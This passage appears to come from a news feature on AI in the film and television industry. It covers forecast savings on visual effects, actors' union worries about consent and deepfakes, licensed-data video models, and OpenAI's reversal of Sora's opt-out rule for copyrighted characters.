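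Most of the savings were still forecasts. Goyer's visual effects supervisor expected the budget of his television series Foundation to fall by a quarter within a year or two, and Goyer was told the show might need 200 effects artists instead of 500. Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former head of DreamWorks Animation and an enthusiast for the technology, predicted that AI would do some 90% of the work on an animated film. Goyer had seen a more modest saving himself when he used an AI tool to cut a three-minute scene to two minutes. The tool produced five imperfect versions, and an hour's work took about five minutes.

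For the actors' union, the main issue was consent. Crabtree-Ireland worried more about someone using AI to make actors say or do things without permission than about AI replacing them altogether. This had happened to him during the vote on the union's 2023 contract, when someone circulated a fake video in which he appeared to urge members to reject it. Writers had won a rule that only humans can receive credit for a script.

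Gordon-Levitt wanted AI companies to share revenue with the people whose work they train on. Asteria, the studio of the actor Natasha Lyonne and her business partner Bryn Mooser, had instead worked with the AI company Moonvalley on a video model that learns only from licensed material. Lyonne was willing to accept a less capable model in return.

The dispute was sharpest over Sora, OpenAI's video app, which at first let users generate other companies' characters unless the owners opted out. After protests, including one from the talent agency CAA, OpenAI changed the rule within days so that owners had to opt in. Dotan compared the episode with the early years of YouTube, which was also relaxed about copyright as it grew. Viacom sued YouTube in 2007, and the two settled in 2014, the year Dotan began covering YouTube for The Information.
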